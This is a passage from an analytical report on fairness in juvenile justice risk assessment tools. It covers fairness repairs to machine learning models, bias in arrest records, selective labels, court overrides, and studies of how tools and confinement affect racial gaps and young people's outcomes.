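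The repair lowered AUC by about 0.01 on average. It brought some gaps in error rates within the acceptable range, which is good evidence that unequal base rates caused much of the problem. But it had little effect on models that used only SAVRY ratings, so base rates were not the whole cause. It also sometimes reversed a gap. The neural network that used background facts wrongly flagged girls less often than boys before the repair and more often afterwards, probably because so few girls were in the data. Foreign status was still the most important factor in the models after the repair for nationality.

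The other repair, called learning fair representations, transforms the data before training to remove information about each person's group. Models trained on the transformed data relied mainly on SAVRY items such as family dynamics and attitude. The repair reduced the gaps by about as much as equalising base rates did, but it lowered AUC by about 0.06 on average. That was roughly the models' whole advantage over the assessors, and for some models the loss was larger than the advantage. The repaired models had AUCs from 0.57 to 0.66, and the assessors' ratings had an AUC of 0.66.

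Both repairs worked partly by raising errors for Spaniards. In the models that used all the information, learning fair representations improved the ratio between the groups' FPRs by flagging more Spaniards who would not have reoffended, without lowering the FPR for foreigners. If each flag can lead to a placement, that repair increases over-intervention among Spaniards and does not reduce it among foreigners.

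Neither repair fixed the gap for Maghrebi young people. Equalising the rates for all foreigners reduced it, but not enough to bring it within the acceptable range, and the neural network's errors then favoured Latin Americans over Spaniards. A repair aimed at a broad category can make one group within it worse off relative to another.

In *Accuracy and Fairness for Juvenile Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk (2019) applies an algorithm to juvenile justice data to illustrate the trade-offs between kinds of fairness, and between fairness and accuracy. He distinguishes the algorithm's performance from bias in the training data and bias in how officials use its output. Berk concludes that statisticians can document the trade-offs, but that no technical solution will satisfy every goal, so the people affected have to strike the balance through the law and the legislature. The Catalan results fit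 this view, since the experiments can measure how much accuracy is lost by correcting for unfairness but can't determine whether the loss is justified.

### Were the models equally accurate for each group?

The two Catalan studies compare tools by overall AUC and don't give separate AUCs for Spaniards and foreigners or for boys and girls. We therefore can't tell whether the models ranked people equally well within each group but gave one group higher scores, or whether they also ranked foreigners less accurately. The data and code are public, so someone could calculate the missing figures.

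Petersen and colleagues came closest, plotting the AUCs for selected subgroups in the larger Catalan dataset. Their model combined many small decision trees and used background facts without any SAVRY ratings. Although the dataset had 4,652 records, more than five times as many as the SAVRY sample, the model's overall AUC was only a little above 0.7. For the small groups, the margins of error were too wide to judge whether the model was fair. Petersen and colleagues argue that when a model does badly for a group because the data on that group are scarce or noisy, collecting more and better data will often help more than adjusting the algorithm.

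The same problem affects the SAVRY results for Maghrebi young people, because those false positive rates are based on 57 people. Suppose a tool's true FPR is 30% for both Maghrebi and Spanish young people. In a sample of 57, chance could easily produce an FPR from 18% to 42%. Dividing that by the Spanish rate of 30% gives a ratio between 0.6 and 1.4, a wider range than the researchers counted as acceptable. The SAVRY's apparent disadvantage for Maghrebi young people could therefore be noise. The almost twofold gap between all foreigners and all Spaniards in the models is much less likely to be noise, because it compares 178 people with 356.

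The error bars in the Catalan studies show how much the results changed when the researchers repeated the training with different random splits of the same 855 people, but not how much they would change with a different 855 people. The distinction matters in adult research too. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) presents a way to check that gaps between racial groups are statistically significant before calling a model biased, and tries it on data about released US prisoners.

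### Other machine learning models for young people

As of 2020, Miron and colleagues knew of no juvenile justice system that used machine learning in this way, but research has continued. In *Scoping review on the integration of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, Argudo Palacios and Mechraoui (2026) looked for peer-reviewed studies since 2016 that combined machine learning with a structured youth tool or compared the two. Of the 23 separate records they found, five qualified, including the Catalan study.

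| Place | Tool | Young people | Best machine learning AUC | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington State | Washington State Juvenile Court Assessment | 227,451 | 0.72 | 0.71 (logistic regression) |
| Florida | Prevention Assessment Tool | 11,472 | 0.74 | 0.74 (logistic regression) |
| Japan | Ministry of Justice Case Assessment Tool | 5,942 | 0.75 | 0.67 (the tool's own score) |
| Singapore | YLS/CMI | 3,744 | 0.69 | 0.64 (logistic regression) |
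| Catalonia | SAVRY | 855 | 0.73 | 0.64 (sum of the risk factors) |

No model had an AUC above 0.75. The gains ranged from nothing to 0.09, and the largest came from comparisons with a tool's own simple score. (The Catalan gain falls to 0.07 when the model is compared with the assessors' ratings.) In the two largest studies, complex models did almost no better than logistic regression fitted to the same data. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from fitting the weights to local records, which a simple formula can do. Singapore is the exception, and Argudo Palacios and Mechraoui think machine learning may help there by capturing factors that matter only in combination. They also warn that a small gain may not justify a model that is harder to inspect and to explain in court.

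The review reports gaps between groups only for the Catalan study, the smallest of the five. The other four cover nearly 250,000 young people. The Washington State records alone probably include enough people from most minority groups to allow far more precise estimates of false positive rates than the Catalan data.

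## How far can the count of false positives be trusted?

Every false positive rate discussed so far depends on official records of who reoffended. Police and courts never learn of many offences, and they learn of a larger share in some places than in others. The decision that follows a risk assessment can also change whether a young person reoffends. Either problem can create an apparent gap in false positive rates between groups or hide a real one.

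### Offences that never reach the record

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 young people with a court case, and 500 in each reoffend within a year. In each neighbourhood, a tool flags 350 of the 500 who reoffend and 150 of the 500 who don't, so its true FPR is 30% in both. Police catch 40% of the reoffenders in the first neighbourhood and 80% in the second, where they patrol more. They catch flagged and unflagged reoffenders at the same rate.

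In the lightly policed neighbourhood, 800 young people have no new record. The tool had flagged 360 of them, so a researcher would report an FPR of 45%. In the heavily policed neighbourhood, 600 have no new record and the tool had flagged 220 of them, so the reported FPR is 37%. The tool works the same way for both groups, but the difference in records makes it appear to wrongly flag a smaller share of the heavily policed group.

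This happens because the people whom researchers count as non-reoffenders include reoffenders whom nobody caught. If u is the share of uncaught reoffenders among everyone without a new record, then:

measured FPR = u × hit rate + (1 − u) × true FPR

The share of recorded non-reoffenders who reoffended without being caught, u, is 300 in 800 in the first neighbourhood and 100 in 600 in the second. Any useful tool flags a larger share of reoffenders than of non-reoffenders, so counting uncaught reoffenders as non-reoffenders raises the measured FPR. Heavier policing catches more of them, which lowers the measured FPR.

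Heavier policing usually affects the scores as well, because most tools count previous offences. Suppose young people in the heavily policed neighbourhood have longer records, so the tool flags 400 of the reoffenders there and 225 of those who do not reoffend.

| Per 1,000 young people, of whom 500 reoffend | Lightly policed | Heavily policed, same flags | Heavily policed, more flags |
|---|---|---|---|
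| Recorded base rate | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| True FPR | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| Measured FPR | 45% | 37% | 51% |
| True PPV | 70% | 70% | 64% |
| Measured PPV | 28% | 56% | 51% |

With the extra flags, the true gap in FPR is 15 percentage points, but the records show only 6. The recorded PPV is even more misleading, because it suggests that flags are right almost twice as often in the heavily policed neighbourhood, when they are right less often. Comparing rearrest rates among people with the same score can't reveal these errors, because the policing that raised the scores also raised the number of rearrests.

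Heavier policing could therefore explain why high-risk ratings in the Canadian SAVRY data were right more often for Indigenous boys than for white boys. If the two groups had been equally violent, the authorities would have had to charge the Indigenous boys about one and a half times as often for the same behaviour to produce this difference. The study did not measure whether they did.

A high-risk label can also increase a young person's chance of being caught. Officers watch young people with this label more closely, so they probably detect more of the offences this group commits, and the tool looks more accurate than it is. Wrongly arresting a flagged young person has the same effect, because a false positive is then counted as a correct prediction.

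### How much do the records miss?

Researchers can estimate how much offending the records miss by asking young people what they have done. In *Scaling up from convictions to self-reported offending*, Theobald, Farrington and colleagues compared interviews with criminal records for 506 Pittsburgh boys followed from age 13 to 24. The boys reported an average of 22 thefts and violent offences for every conviction. The gap is smaller when we count people instead of offences, because someone who offends repeatedly has many chances to be caught. Between ages 13 and 17, 2.4 boys reported offending for every one whose case reached court. That is a detection rate of about 42%, close to the 40% in the example.

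Among young people already in the justice system, self-reports and records are only loosely related. In *Youth recidivism*, Holloway, Irgens and colleagues (2024) followed 401 people aged 12 to 18 in the north-eastern United States for two years after their first contact with a court. The researchers asked which of 23 delinquent acts they had committed in the previous four months. The number of acts had a correlation of 0.24 with the arrests the young people later reported and 0.11 with new charges in court records (0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement). For girls, the correlation with new charges was close to zero.

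Part of that weakness comes from timing, because someone can behave differently in the two years after an interview. The result still suggests that new charges are a poor measure of delinquency, especially for girls. Holloway and colleagues found no racial or ethnic differences in arrests or charges, but their sample included only 43 Black young people.

Under-recording affects the gap between groups only if it is unequal, as it clearly is for drugs. In *Addressing Systemic Bias in Violence Risk Assessment*, Sreenivasan, DiCiro and colleagues (2022) cite research showing that police are more likely to arrest Black young people for using and selling drugs, although Black young people are less likely to do either. They also quote the researchers Gina Vincent and Jodi Viljoen, who warn that risk tools fail to distinguish who is likely to do harm from "who is likely to get apprehended".

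For violence, the records may be biased in the other direction. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) covers about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 US states, each with one victim and one offender. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The difference was largest for robbery (36% and 19%) and small for murder and rape. Much of the overall difference came from where people lived. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89% involved a Black offender, and in 54% in the Nashville area, where 57% did. Within each city, the arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar.

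Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. If fewer Black reoffenders are caught for assault and robbery, the records exaggerate the FPR for Black people rather than understate it. This may not apply to young people, since race had little association with arrest among young offenders once the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of the crime. The data also leave out unreported violence.

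Whether the count of false positives is too high or too low depends on what the tool forecasts. When the outcome is any arrest, which includes drug possession and other offences that police find by looking for them, heavier policing probably makes the count too low for Black young people. When the outcome is violence, we can't be confident of the direction of the error.

### Low scores and unequal records in Florida

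If a tool measures risk equally well in two groups, young people with similar low scores should have similar outcomes in both. Williams (2026) tested this in *Racial Differences in Juvenile Recidivism Rates for Youth with Low Dynamic Risk*, a master's thesis at Arizona State University. The thesis used Florida records on 7,117 young people on probation or in other community programmes, each assessed at least four times with the community version of the PACT. Williams selected the third of them with the lowest scores on changeable factors such as school, friends and attitudes. This is not the same group that Florida officially rates low risk.

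Within a year, 51.5% of the Black young people in this group and 38.8% of the white ones had a new arrest, a new court finding against them or a placement. After Williams weighted the two groups to match on factors including criminal history, age, sex, family problems and neighbourhood disadvantage, the rates were closer, at 52.6% and 42.5%.

The title's "low dynamic risk" is relative. Nearly half of the lowest-scoring third had a recorded new outcome, compared with 55% of the middle third and 54% of the top third, so the score barely distinguished the groups. Young people matched on such a weak score may still have differed in risk in ways it did not capture.

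Williams thinks closer surveillance and harsher responses by officials may explain part of the gap, but the records can't show how much. If the matched groups had offended equally often, a detection rate only about 24% higher for Black young people would produce the whole difference. The outcome also includes placement, which is a decision by officials, not an offence.

According to the records, the score underestimates Black young people's risk, and the obvious correction is for an agency to raise their scores. If the gap between scores and records comes from surveillance, raising the scores would flag more Black young people who would not have offended.

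### Does a fairer tool have to be less accurate?

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) explain in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* how a tool that gets better at predicting arrest can get worse at predicting offending. They use "label bias" for any case in which the recorded outcome differs systematically from the one we care about.

If two people have the same number of past arrests but only one lives in a heavily policed area, that one has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to arrest. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, the person in the heavily policed area is also less likely to offend again, but still more likely to be rearrested. In simulations, adding the neighbourhood to a model therefore improved its forecasts of arrest and worsened its forecasts of offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues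 conclude that developers should leave out an item if, given everything else in the model, it is linked to arrest and to offending in opposite directions. Developers can check the link with arrest, but usually have to make assumptions about the link with offending.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, apply similar reasoning to the claim that fairness makes a tool less accurate and so reduces public safety. They trained a model on the COMPAS data and adjusted it until it classified Black and other defendants as high risk at nearly the same rate. The adjustment reduced its accuracy in predicting rearrest, mostly for Black defendants.

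After the adjustment, the number of defendants rated high risk who had no new arrest fell from 90 to 3, while the number rated low risk who were rearrested rose from 231 to 421. (The article swaps the labels for these two kinds of error in this passage.) The adjusted model wrongly flagged almost no one of any race, but it missed 190 more people who were rearrested.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that this apparent loss of safety is not real, because rearrest is a biased measure of offending. They report that Black people make up about 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests, and they say there is no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. Since the accuracy test uses rearrest, a model that corrects the bias will fail the test even if it predicts offending better.

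As the article argues, a test based on rearrests can't measure the loss of safety, but that doesn't mean the loss is zero. The article's adjustment is right if the two groups offend at the same rate, as in the example of the two neighbourhoods, but it overcorrects if the rates differ. The article notes that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, and that lack of data doesn't show that the rates are equal.

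There is also some evidence that arrest data reflect the racial make-up of offenders more accurately for some offences than for others. According to Fogliato and colleagues, the racial make-up of violent offenders in victims' reports, which do not depend on whether police made an arrest, roughly matches that in arrest data. Brame and Piquero (2008) note that the over-representation of Black people is somewhat lower in self-reports than in official records, especially for less serious crime, which implies that some over-representation remains in self-reports.

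A real difference in offending would not make the scores fair, since its causes may lie outside the young person's control. *Hiding Injustice* (Goddard and Havertong, 2026) criticises youth tools on these grounds, saying in its subtitle that they "individualize" exposure to violence, health disparities and unmet needs that whole groups share. For example, a boy who grows up around shootings may get a higher score for his friends' behaviour or his own aggression, as if these were simply facts about him. Better crime records would not answer this objection.

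### When the decision changes the outcome

Even a perfect record of offences would not show who was a false positive, because courts act on their beliefs about risk, and their actions can change who offends. Among young people rated high risk, a boy who would have reoffended counts as a false positive if a court locks him up and he has no chance to offend. So does a girl who would have reoffended without a programme's help. Confinement can also push young people towards crime, and anyone rated high risk who offends for that reason counts as a correct prediction.

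Suppose 400 of 1,000 young people would reoffend within a year if left at home. A tool flags 240 of them and 150 of the other 600, so its true FPR is 25%. A court sends half of the flagged young people to a facility for that year, 120 who would have reoffended and 75 who would not. The measured FPR depends on how researchers handle these 195 in their analysis.

| How researchers treat those placed | Flagged, no new record | Everyone with no new record | Measured FPR |
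|---|---|---|---|
| Count the year they spent locked up | 270 | 720 | 37.5% |
| Leave them out of the study | 75 | 525 | 14.3% |
| Follow them for a year after release, when confinement has pushed 25 of the 75 into crime | 125 | 575 | 21.7% |

The last row assumes that the 120 who would have reoffended still do so after release. If a second group had the same true risk but the court placed none of its members, its measured FPR would be 25%. The tool would then seem unfair to the first group by 12.5 points under the first method, but would seem to favour it by almost 11 points under the second. The third method also makes the tool look better because confinement harmed 25 young people.

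The second method is sometimes unavoidable, because people who were never released have no outcome to count. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail, where we can observe whether someone would miss their trial or commit a new crime only if a judge releases them. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives an example from child welfare, where some outcomes, such as a move into foster care, are recorded only for families the agency investigated.

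*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on such records estimates how likely reoffending is among people whom someone chose to release, rather than how likely a person is to reoffend. If judges released only those Black teenagers who had unusually strong support at home, and the records did not mention that support, the model would underestimate the risk of the other Black teenagers. Similarly, *Ground(less) Truth* notes that models trained on past outcomes underestimate the risk of high-risk people who respond well to an intervention, so a model might advise against the help that had worked.

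Researchers can partly work around the missing outcomes when similar cases reach different judges more or less at random. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have detained, and their outcomes show what the strict judge's detainees might have done if released. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses these differences between judges both to train and to test models. The method gives no direct evidence about young people whom every judge would detain. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes filling in some missing outcomes with experts' judgements where the experts consistently agree, but that would preserve any prejudice they share.

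The table shows how each problem changes the measured FPR of the group it affects more.

| What happens more often in one group | That group's measured FPR |
|---|---|
| Police catch those who reoffend | Falls |
| Police arrest flagged young people who did nothing | Falls |
| Custody or a successful programme prevents flagged young people from offending | Rises |
| Researchers leave out flagged young people who are in custody | Usually falls |
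| Confinement pushes flagged young people into crime | Falls |

Courts may also often lock up members of a group that police watch closely, so these errors can partly cancel out. No one can tell which error is larger unless a study reports how long each group spent in custody during the follow-up.

The Catalan data avoid part of the problem. The assessments came near the end of each sentence and the follow-up began after it, so serving the original sentence didn't hide anyone's outcome. The twofold gap between foreigners and Spaniards in the machine learning models therefore can't come from courts acting on the models' forecasts or from leaving out people still serving that sentence.

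The timing doesn't solve the recording problem, because police may have watched foreigners more closely. Foreigners who left Catalonia and reoffended elsewhere might also have had no new Catalan record, which would inflate their measured FPR. The data show how often young people reoffended after serving their sentence, so the rates already include any good or harm the sentence did. A court choosing a sentence needs to know what the young person would do under each option, including staying at home.

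## How often does a high score lead to restrictive placement?

A high score usually informs a probation officer's recommendation, which a judge can accept or reject. Most evaluations report how many young people a court placed overall rather than by risk level, so there is no reliable general figure for the share of high scorers placed away from home. Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention*, reviewed 22 studies of what happened when agencies introduced risk tools, and only six gave placement rates by risk level.

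### From the score to the judge

In Florida, for example, under Department of Juvenile Justice rules, a juvenile probation officer interviews the young person and the parents and does a risk and needs assessment. The officer uses it to advise the prosecutor on how to proceed with the case, and to write a report for the court if the judge orders one.

Officers use a disposition matrix to get from a risk band to a recommended sentence. Wayne State University's *What is a disposition matrix?* (2023) explains that each combination of risk level and offence seriousness leads to a range of options instead of a single sentence. In its example, Florida's matrix, the rows show the most serious current offence and the columns show the risk of reoffending, as assessed by the PACT. The matrix guides what officers recommend to the court (Baglivio, Greenwald and Russell, 2015, *Assessing the Implications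 of a Structured Decision-Making Tool for Recidivism*).

The seriousness of a young person's offence often doesn't match their assessed risk of reoffending. *Using a Decision Matrix to Guide Juvenile Dispositions* notes that 42% of Florida's violent offenders had a low assessed risk, and fewer than 20% had a high one. A disposition grid based only on the offence, which is the more common kind, would treat them all alike. Adding the risk level can therefore spare many young people a heavy sentence, but two who committed the same offence can then get different recommendations because their predicted risk differs.

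In a sample matrix from the Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Deep End Resource Guide 7d Disposition Matrices*, a low-risk young person with a violent offence gets a Level 2 response, while one at medium or high risk can get Level 2 or Level 3. Mistakenly labelling a low-risk young person as high-risk therefore makes Level 3 possible, and the officer and the judge decide whether to use it.

Florida judges can depart from the recommendation if they give adequate reasons. In *J.S. v. State* (Florida District Court of Appeal, 2008), a young person had pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm on school property. The department recommended probation, but the judge agreed to the prosecution's request for a residential programme. The appeal court reversed the decision because the judge hadn't explained it well enough.

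### Who gets more than the tool recommends?

An override is a decision to depart from the score or from the recommendation based on it. The best evidence on overrides for young people comes from a study of 56,913 Florida cases from 2012 to 2015, which Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent (2024) review in *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments*. Black young people were more likely than white ones to get a harsher disposition than the matrix recommended, while Hispanic and white young people did not differ. The review doesn't give the rate of these upward overrides.

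Other research also suggests that officials tend to be stricter than a tool when they depart from it. Viljoen and colleagues describe a randomised trial of bail guidelines for adults in Philadelphia, in which judges mostly agreed with the guidelines but usually chose something more restrictive when they disagreed. In a study of youth detention in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials also tended to be stricter than the tool. In a small Louisiana study, however, overrides may have helped some Black young people avoid further involvement with the courts.

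Unequal overrides add to the tool's errors. In the earlier example of a calibrated tool, the FPR was 20% in group A and 48% in group B. Suppose a court places everyone labeled high-risk, and also places 5% of the unflagged non-reoffenders in group A and 15% of those in group B. The court then wrongly places 24% of A's non-reoffenders and 56% of B's, so the gap grows from 28 points to 32. An audit of the tool alone would miss the extra four points.

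Politics can also change what a score leads to. After a teenager allegedly murdered a British tourist in a widely reported case, Florida broadened its criteria for detaining young people and apparently adjusted its detention tool to match. In Philadelphia, overrides became very common as the political climate changed, and detention rose.

### How many young people are confined?

US facilities held about 31,900 young people in 2023 because of juvenile or criminal cases, according to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Youth Confinement* (2025). That number has fallen by more than 70% in 25 years, but the US still confines young people at more than twice the average global rate. The organisation, which campaigns against mass incarceration, estimates that nearly 45% of those held could probably go home safely.

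Racial gaps begin well before a judge considers placement. From 2019 to 2023, Black children in Connecticut were referred to court at nearly five times the rate of white children, and Latino children at about 1.8 times the white rate, according to state data reported by Connecticut Public (2024). These gaps can persist or widen while confinement falls. Viljoen and colleagues cite a report on the Juvenile Detention Alternatives Initiative, a US reform programme that combines screening tools with alternatives to detention. Annual admissions to detention fell by 49% across 164 sites, with a larger drop for white young people than for young people of colour.

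### What happens when an agency introduces a tool?

Viljoen and colleagues reviewed 22 studies covering about 1.4 million adolescents and adults, and 13 of the studies are about adolescents. They combined the results as odds ratios. The odds of placement are the chance of being placed divided by the chance of not being placed, and an odds ratio below 1 means placement was less likely with the tool.

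| Decision | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All restrictive placements | 0.63 | 0.48 to 0.82 |
| The same, without studies at serious risk of bias | 0.70 | 0.44 to 1.10 |
| Detention before trial | 0.52 | 0.36 to 0.75 |
| Placement after a conviction or juvenile court finding | 0.86 | 0.59 to 1.26 |

If a court would have placed 40 of every 100 people without a tool, an odds ratio of 0.63 means it would place about 30 with one. However, 13 of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias. Many compared the years before and after an agency adopted a tool without checking that the two groups were similar, at a time when confinement was falling anyway. Some agencies also introduced other reforms alongside the tool. In New Jersey, for example, detention fell from 67% to 40% in a study of the Alternatives Initiative, which includes much more than a tool.

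Excluding the weakest studies changes the estimate only a little, but it widens the interval enough to include no effect. The reviewers rated the strength of the evidence that tools reduce placements as low. The evidence of a reduction is weaker still for sentences, which can confine a young person for much longer than pretrial detention.

Results also vary between places using the same tools. In a study of 1,694 young people at six US sites that adopted the SAVRY or the YLS/CMI, placement rates fell at two sites, from 46–47% to 31–33%, stayed about the same at three, and rose at one, from 8% to 21%. The tools may have pulled courts towards a common standard, but unusually high or low rates also tend to move back towards the average on their own. Staff didn't always use the tools, and at one site they assessed only 42% of the young people they should have.

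The six studies that report figures separately by risk level are the most useful for understanding false positives. In five of them, placements of low-risk people fell. Placements of high-risk people rose in two studies, did not change in one and fell slightly in two. One of the increases was in New York City, where the overall share of young people in detention fell from 32% to 24%.

A risk tool can move placements from low scorers to high scorers. A young person who would not have reoffended then benefits from a low score and is harmed by a high one. In a group with a higher false positive rate, a larger share of these young people are harmed, even if fewer of the group's members are placed than before.

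Placing fewer people did not lead to more recorded reoffending. Across the sites where placements fell, the odds ratio for any reoffending was 0.93 (interval 0.80 to 1.08). This suggests many of the avoided placements would not have prevented much crime, though the studies were too varied to rule out a small increase in reoffending at some sites.

Risk tools can also be used earlier, to keep cases out of court. In Connecticut, local diversion teams assess a young person's risk and write a plan, which may include counselling, mentoring or community service. Those who complete the plan avoid court (Connecticut Public, *CT policy would prioritize alternatives to arrest for kids*, 2026). In November 2026, state officials credited screening for risks and needs with a drop in court referrals and more use of diversion (Allen, *Officials: 'Risk assessment' model leading to fewer juveniles in court*,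 2026).

That is encouraging, but it is the officials' own explanation, and referrals can also fall because police make fewer arrests.

### Do tools widen racial gaps?

Lawson and colleagues found 21 articles, all from the United States, on how risk tools affect racial and ethnic gaps in legal decisions. Ten found no effect on these gaps. The reviewers classed eight as showing a benefit and three as showing that a tool made outcomes more unequal. One of those three found that low-risk white adults got longer probation sentences than Black adults with similar scores. The other two found harsher treatment of Black defendants, and the reviewers rated both as weak. They rated eight of the 21 articles weak, seven moderate and six strong.

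Of the eight studies counted as showing benefits, only three point to narrower gaps, and one of those is a simulation of how a prison system could assign its programmes. In two of the other five, white defendants gained more than Black defendants. Another two followed only people from minority groups, so they couldn't measure a gap. The last, on youth detention in Allegheny County, found that detention rates fell by similar amounts for Black and white young people.

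The review's text says that five articles concern young people, but its tables list six.

| Place | Young people | Decision | Result | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multnomah County, Oregon | 18,788 | Detention | Fell for all, and the racial gap narrowed | Weak |
| New Jersey | 1,432 | Detention | Tool had a similar effect in each group | Moderate |
| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | 2,098 | Detention | Similar falls for Black and white young people | Weak |
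| Louisiana | 202 | Detention | Similar numbers of Black young people detained before and after | Weak |
| Florida, 2006–2008 | 26,681 | Sentence | Tool had a similar effect in each group | Moderate |
| Florida, 2012–2015 | 56,913 | Sentence | Black young people more often sentenced above the matrix | Strong |

The Oregon result shows that the design of a tool can matter. Admissions to detention fell by 57% for Black young people and 41% for white ones. The developers had tried to avoid racial bias, for example by asking whether a responsible adult was available instead of whether the family was intact. But the county was also part of the Alternatives Initiative, so the tool may not account for the whole drop.

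Lawson and colleagues conclude that there is enough evidence to support using risk tools, especially for pretrial decisions. Their conclusion is reasonable for adult bail, which most of the articles cover. It is harder to extend to young people's sentences, because neither Florida study has data from before the tool was introduced, so they can't show whether Black young people would have done better or worse without it.

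### Allegheny County's child-welfare tool

The most detailed recent study of a tool's effect on racial gaps is about child protection. Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County who take reports of neglect have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports to investigate. The tool uses county records to predict whether a court will remove a child from home within two years, and shows staff a score from 1 to 20. If the score is above 17 and a child is 16 or under, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to. The investigators who visit the family don't see the score.

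Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared 79,725 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool cut that gap by 3.3 points.

The gap in removals from home within three months also shrank, by about 1.7 points, or 48%. The researchers used abuse reports as a comparison group because state law requires staff to investigate all of them, so the tool couldn't change that decision. The estimate is uncertain, since it is significant only at the 10% level, but a simpler comparison without the abuse reports gave a similar 1.9 points. Two of the three researchers disclose that they helped build the tool.

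Critics had expected the tool to widen racial gaps. A study reported by Medical Xpress (2022) estimated that the tool alone would have recommended investigating two-thirds of the Black children in reports and about half of the others. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the county never intended the tool to work without people. Both findings could be right, because families are affected by the decisions staff make with the tool. The high-risk default had the largest effect on the gap, and the staff members with the widest racial gaps moved closer to their colleagues.

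The study also shows that errors can remain unequal even when the gap in decisions narrows. Rittenhouse and colleagues count an investigation as a false positive if no child is removed within six months. As a share of all reports, false positives fell from 42.8% to 41.2% for Black children and from 37.0% to 35.6% for white children, so the gap between the groups hardly changed (5.8 points before, 5.6 after). Among the highest-risk reports, false positives increased. This measure is only a rough guide, because some of the investigations classed as false positives may have helped families, and a removal can be a mistake.

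### Why a smaller gap can leave harmful errors

A tool with unequal false positive rates can narrow a racial gap in placement if people's unaided decisions were even more unequal. In the calibrated tool example, group A has 680 non-reoffenders and group B has 540. If the court placed 25% of the non-reoffenders in group A and 65% of those in group B before it had the tool, and now places exactly the youths the tool flags, both percentages fall and the gap between them narrows.

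| Non-reoffenders placed | Group A | Group B | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court without the tool | 170 (25%) | 351 (65%) | 40 points | 521 |
| Court that follows the tool | 136 (20%) | 261 (48%) | 28 points | 397 |
| Court that places more of group A | 306 (45%) | 324 (60%) | 15 points | 630 |

Following the tool is better for both groups than the court's earlier practice, so a legislator choosing between the two has good reason to adopt it. But the court still places 397 young people who would not have reoffended, nearly two-thirds of them from group B. The comparison with the old practice doesn't make those placements useful or harmless, or show that the tool is better than other options, such as a higher threshold or a rule against placing anyone for a minor offence.

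The last row has the smallest gap and the most mistaken placements, because the court reduces the disparity mainly by treating group A more harshly. Allegheny County's early *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) found a similar pattern in child protection, where the gap in open cases shrank because staff opened more cases for white children. That may have helped more children in danger, but a similar change in youth justice would send more white young people to facilities without sparing any Black ones. The Catalan repair had the same problem, because it wrongly flagged more Spaniards.

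## What does confinement do to young people?

The harm of a mistaken high-risk label depends largely on how confinement affects a young person who could have stayed at home. Researchers in Chicago and Michigan found that custody made young people less likely to finish school and more likely to end up in the adult justice system. In Louisiana, custody led to more drug convictions but fewer property convictions, and in Washington State it seems to have reduced reoffending.

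### Why a simple comparison misleads

In Louisiana, 55% of the young people whom juvenile courts sent to secure custody had an adult conviction by age 25, compared with 34% of those who got probation or a non-secure placement such as a group home. Part of this gap of 21 percentage points exists because judges tend to lock up young people with more serious charges and more difficult lives, who are more likely to offend again wherever they are sent.

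Eren and Mocan, in *Juvenile Punishment, High School Graduation and Adult Crime*, adjusted for age, sex, race, offence, court and year, and the gap fell to 12 points. But the records leave out things a judge may notice, such as remorse or the parents' circumstances. With a method that doesn't need complete records, the estimated effect of custody was 1 point, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

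The method works where judges differ in severity and receive cases more or less at random. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 young people at random to a strict judge and 1,000 to a lenient one. The strict judge confines 300 and the lenient one 200. Years later, 400 of the strict judge's group and 380 of the lenient judge's group have been to adult prison. Random assignment makes the two groups alike to begin with, so the 100 extra confinements presumably caused the 20 extra imprisonments. The estimate is a ratio:

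effect of confinement = difference in later outcomes ÷ difference in confinement rates

Dividing 2 points by 10 points gives 0.20, so confinement raised the chance of adult prison by 20 percentage points for the young people whom only the strict judge would have confined. In practice, for each case, researchers measure the judge's severity by the share of young people that the judge confined in all other cases.

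This reasoning needs three assumptions. Cases must reach judges at random, which researchers check by comparing the young people assigned to strict and lenient judges. A judge who is strict in general must not be unusually lenient with some kinds of case. The judge must affect a young person's later life only through the decision to confine.

That last assumption can fail if strict judges also convict more people, because conviction may itself do harm. A 2025 article on adult felony cases in Virginia, *Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism*, found that conviction without custody led to a lasting rise in reoffending, while custody led only to a short-term fall. This is less of a worry in the two youth studies that use judges, because 96% of the young people who came before the court in Chicago were found guilty, and the Louisiana data include only young people found guilty.

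### Chicago

Aizer and Doyle (2015), in *Juvenile Incarceration, Human Capital and Future Crime*, linked the school, juvenile court and adult prison records of 37,692 young people. Their first cases came before 62 judges, mostly in the 1990s, when they were aged 10 to 16. A young person's neighbourhood determined the court calendar, and the timing of the case determined which judge on that calendar heard it. The judges mainly chose between probation alone and custody followed by probation. Custody typically lasted one to two months.

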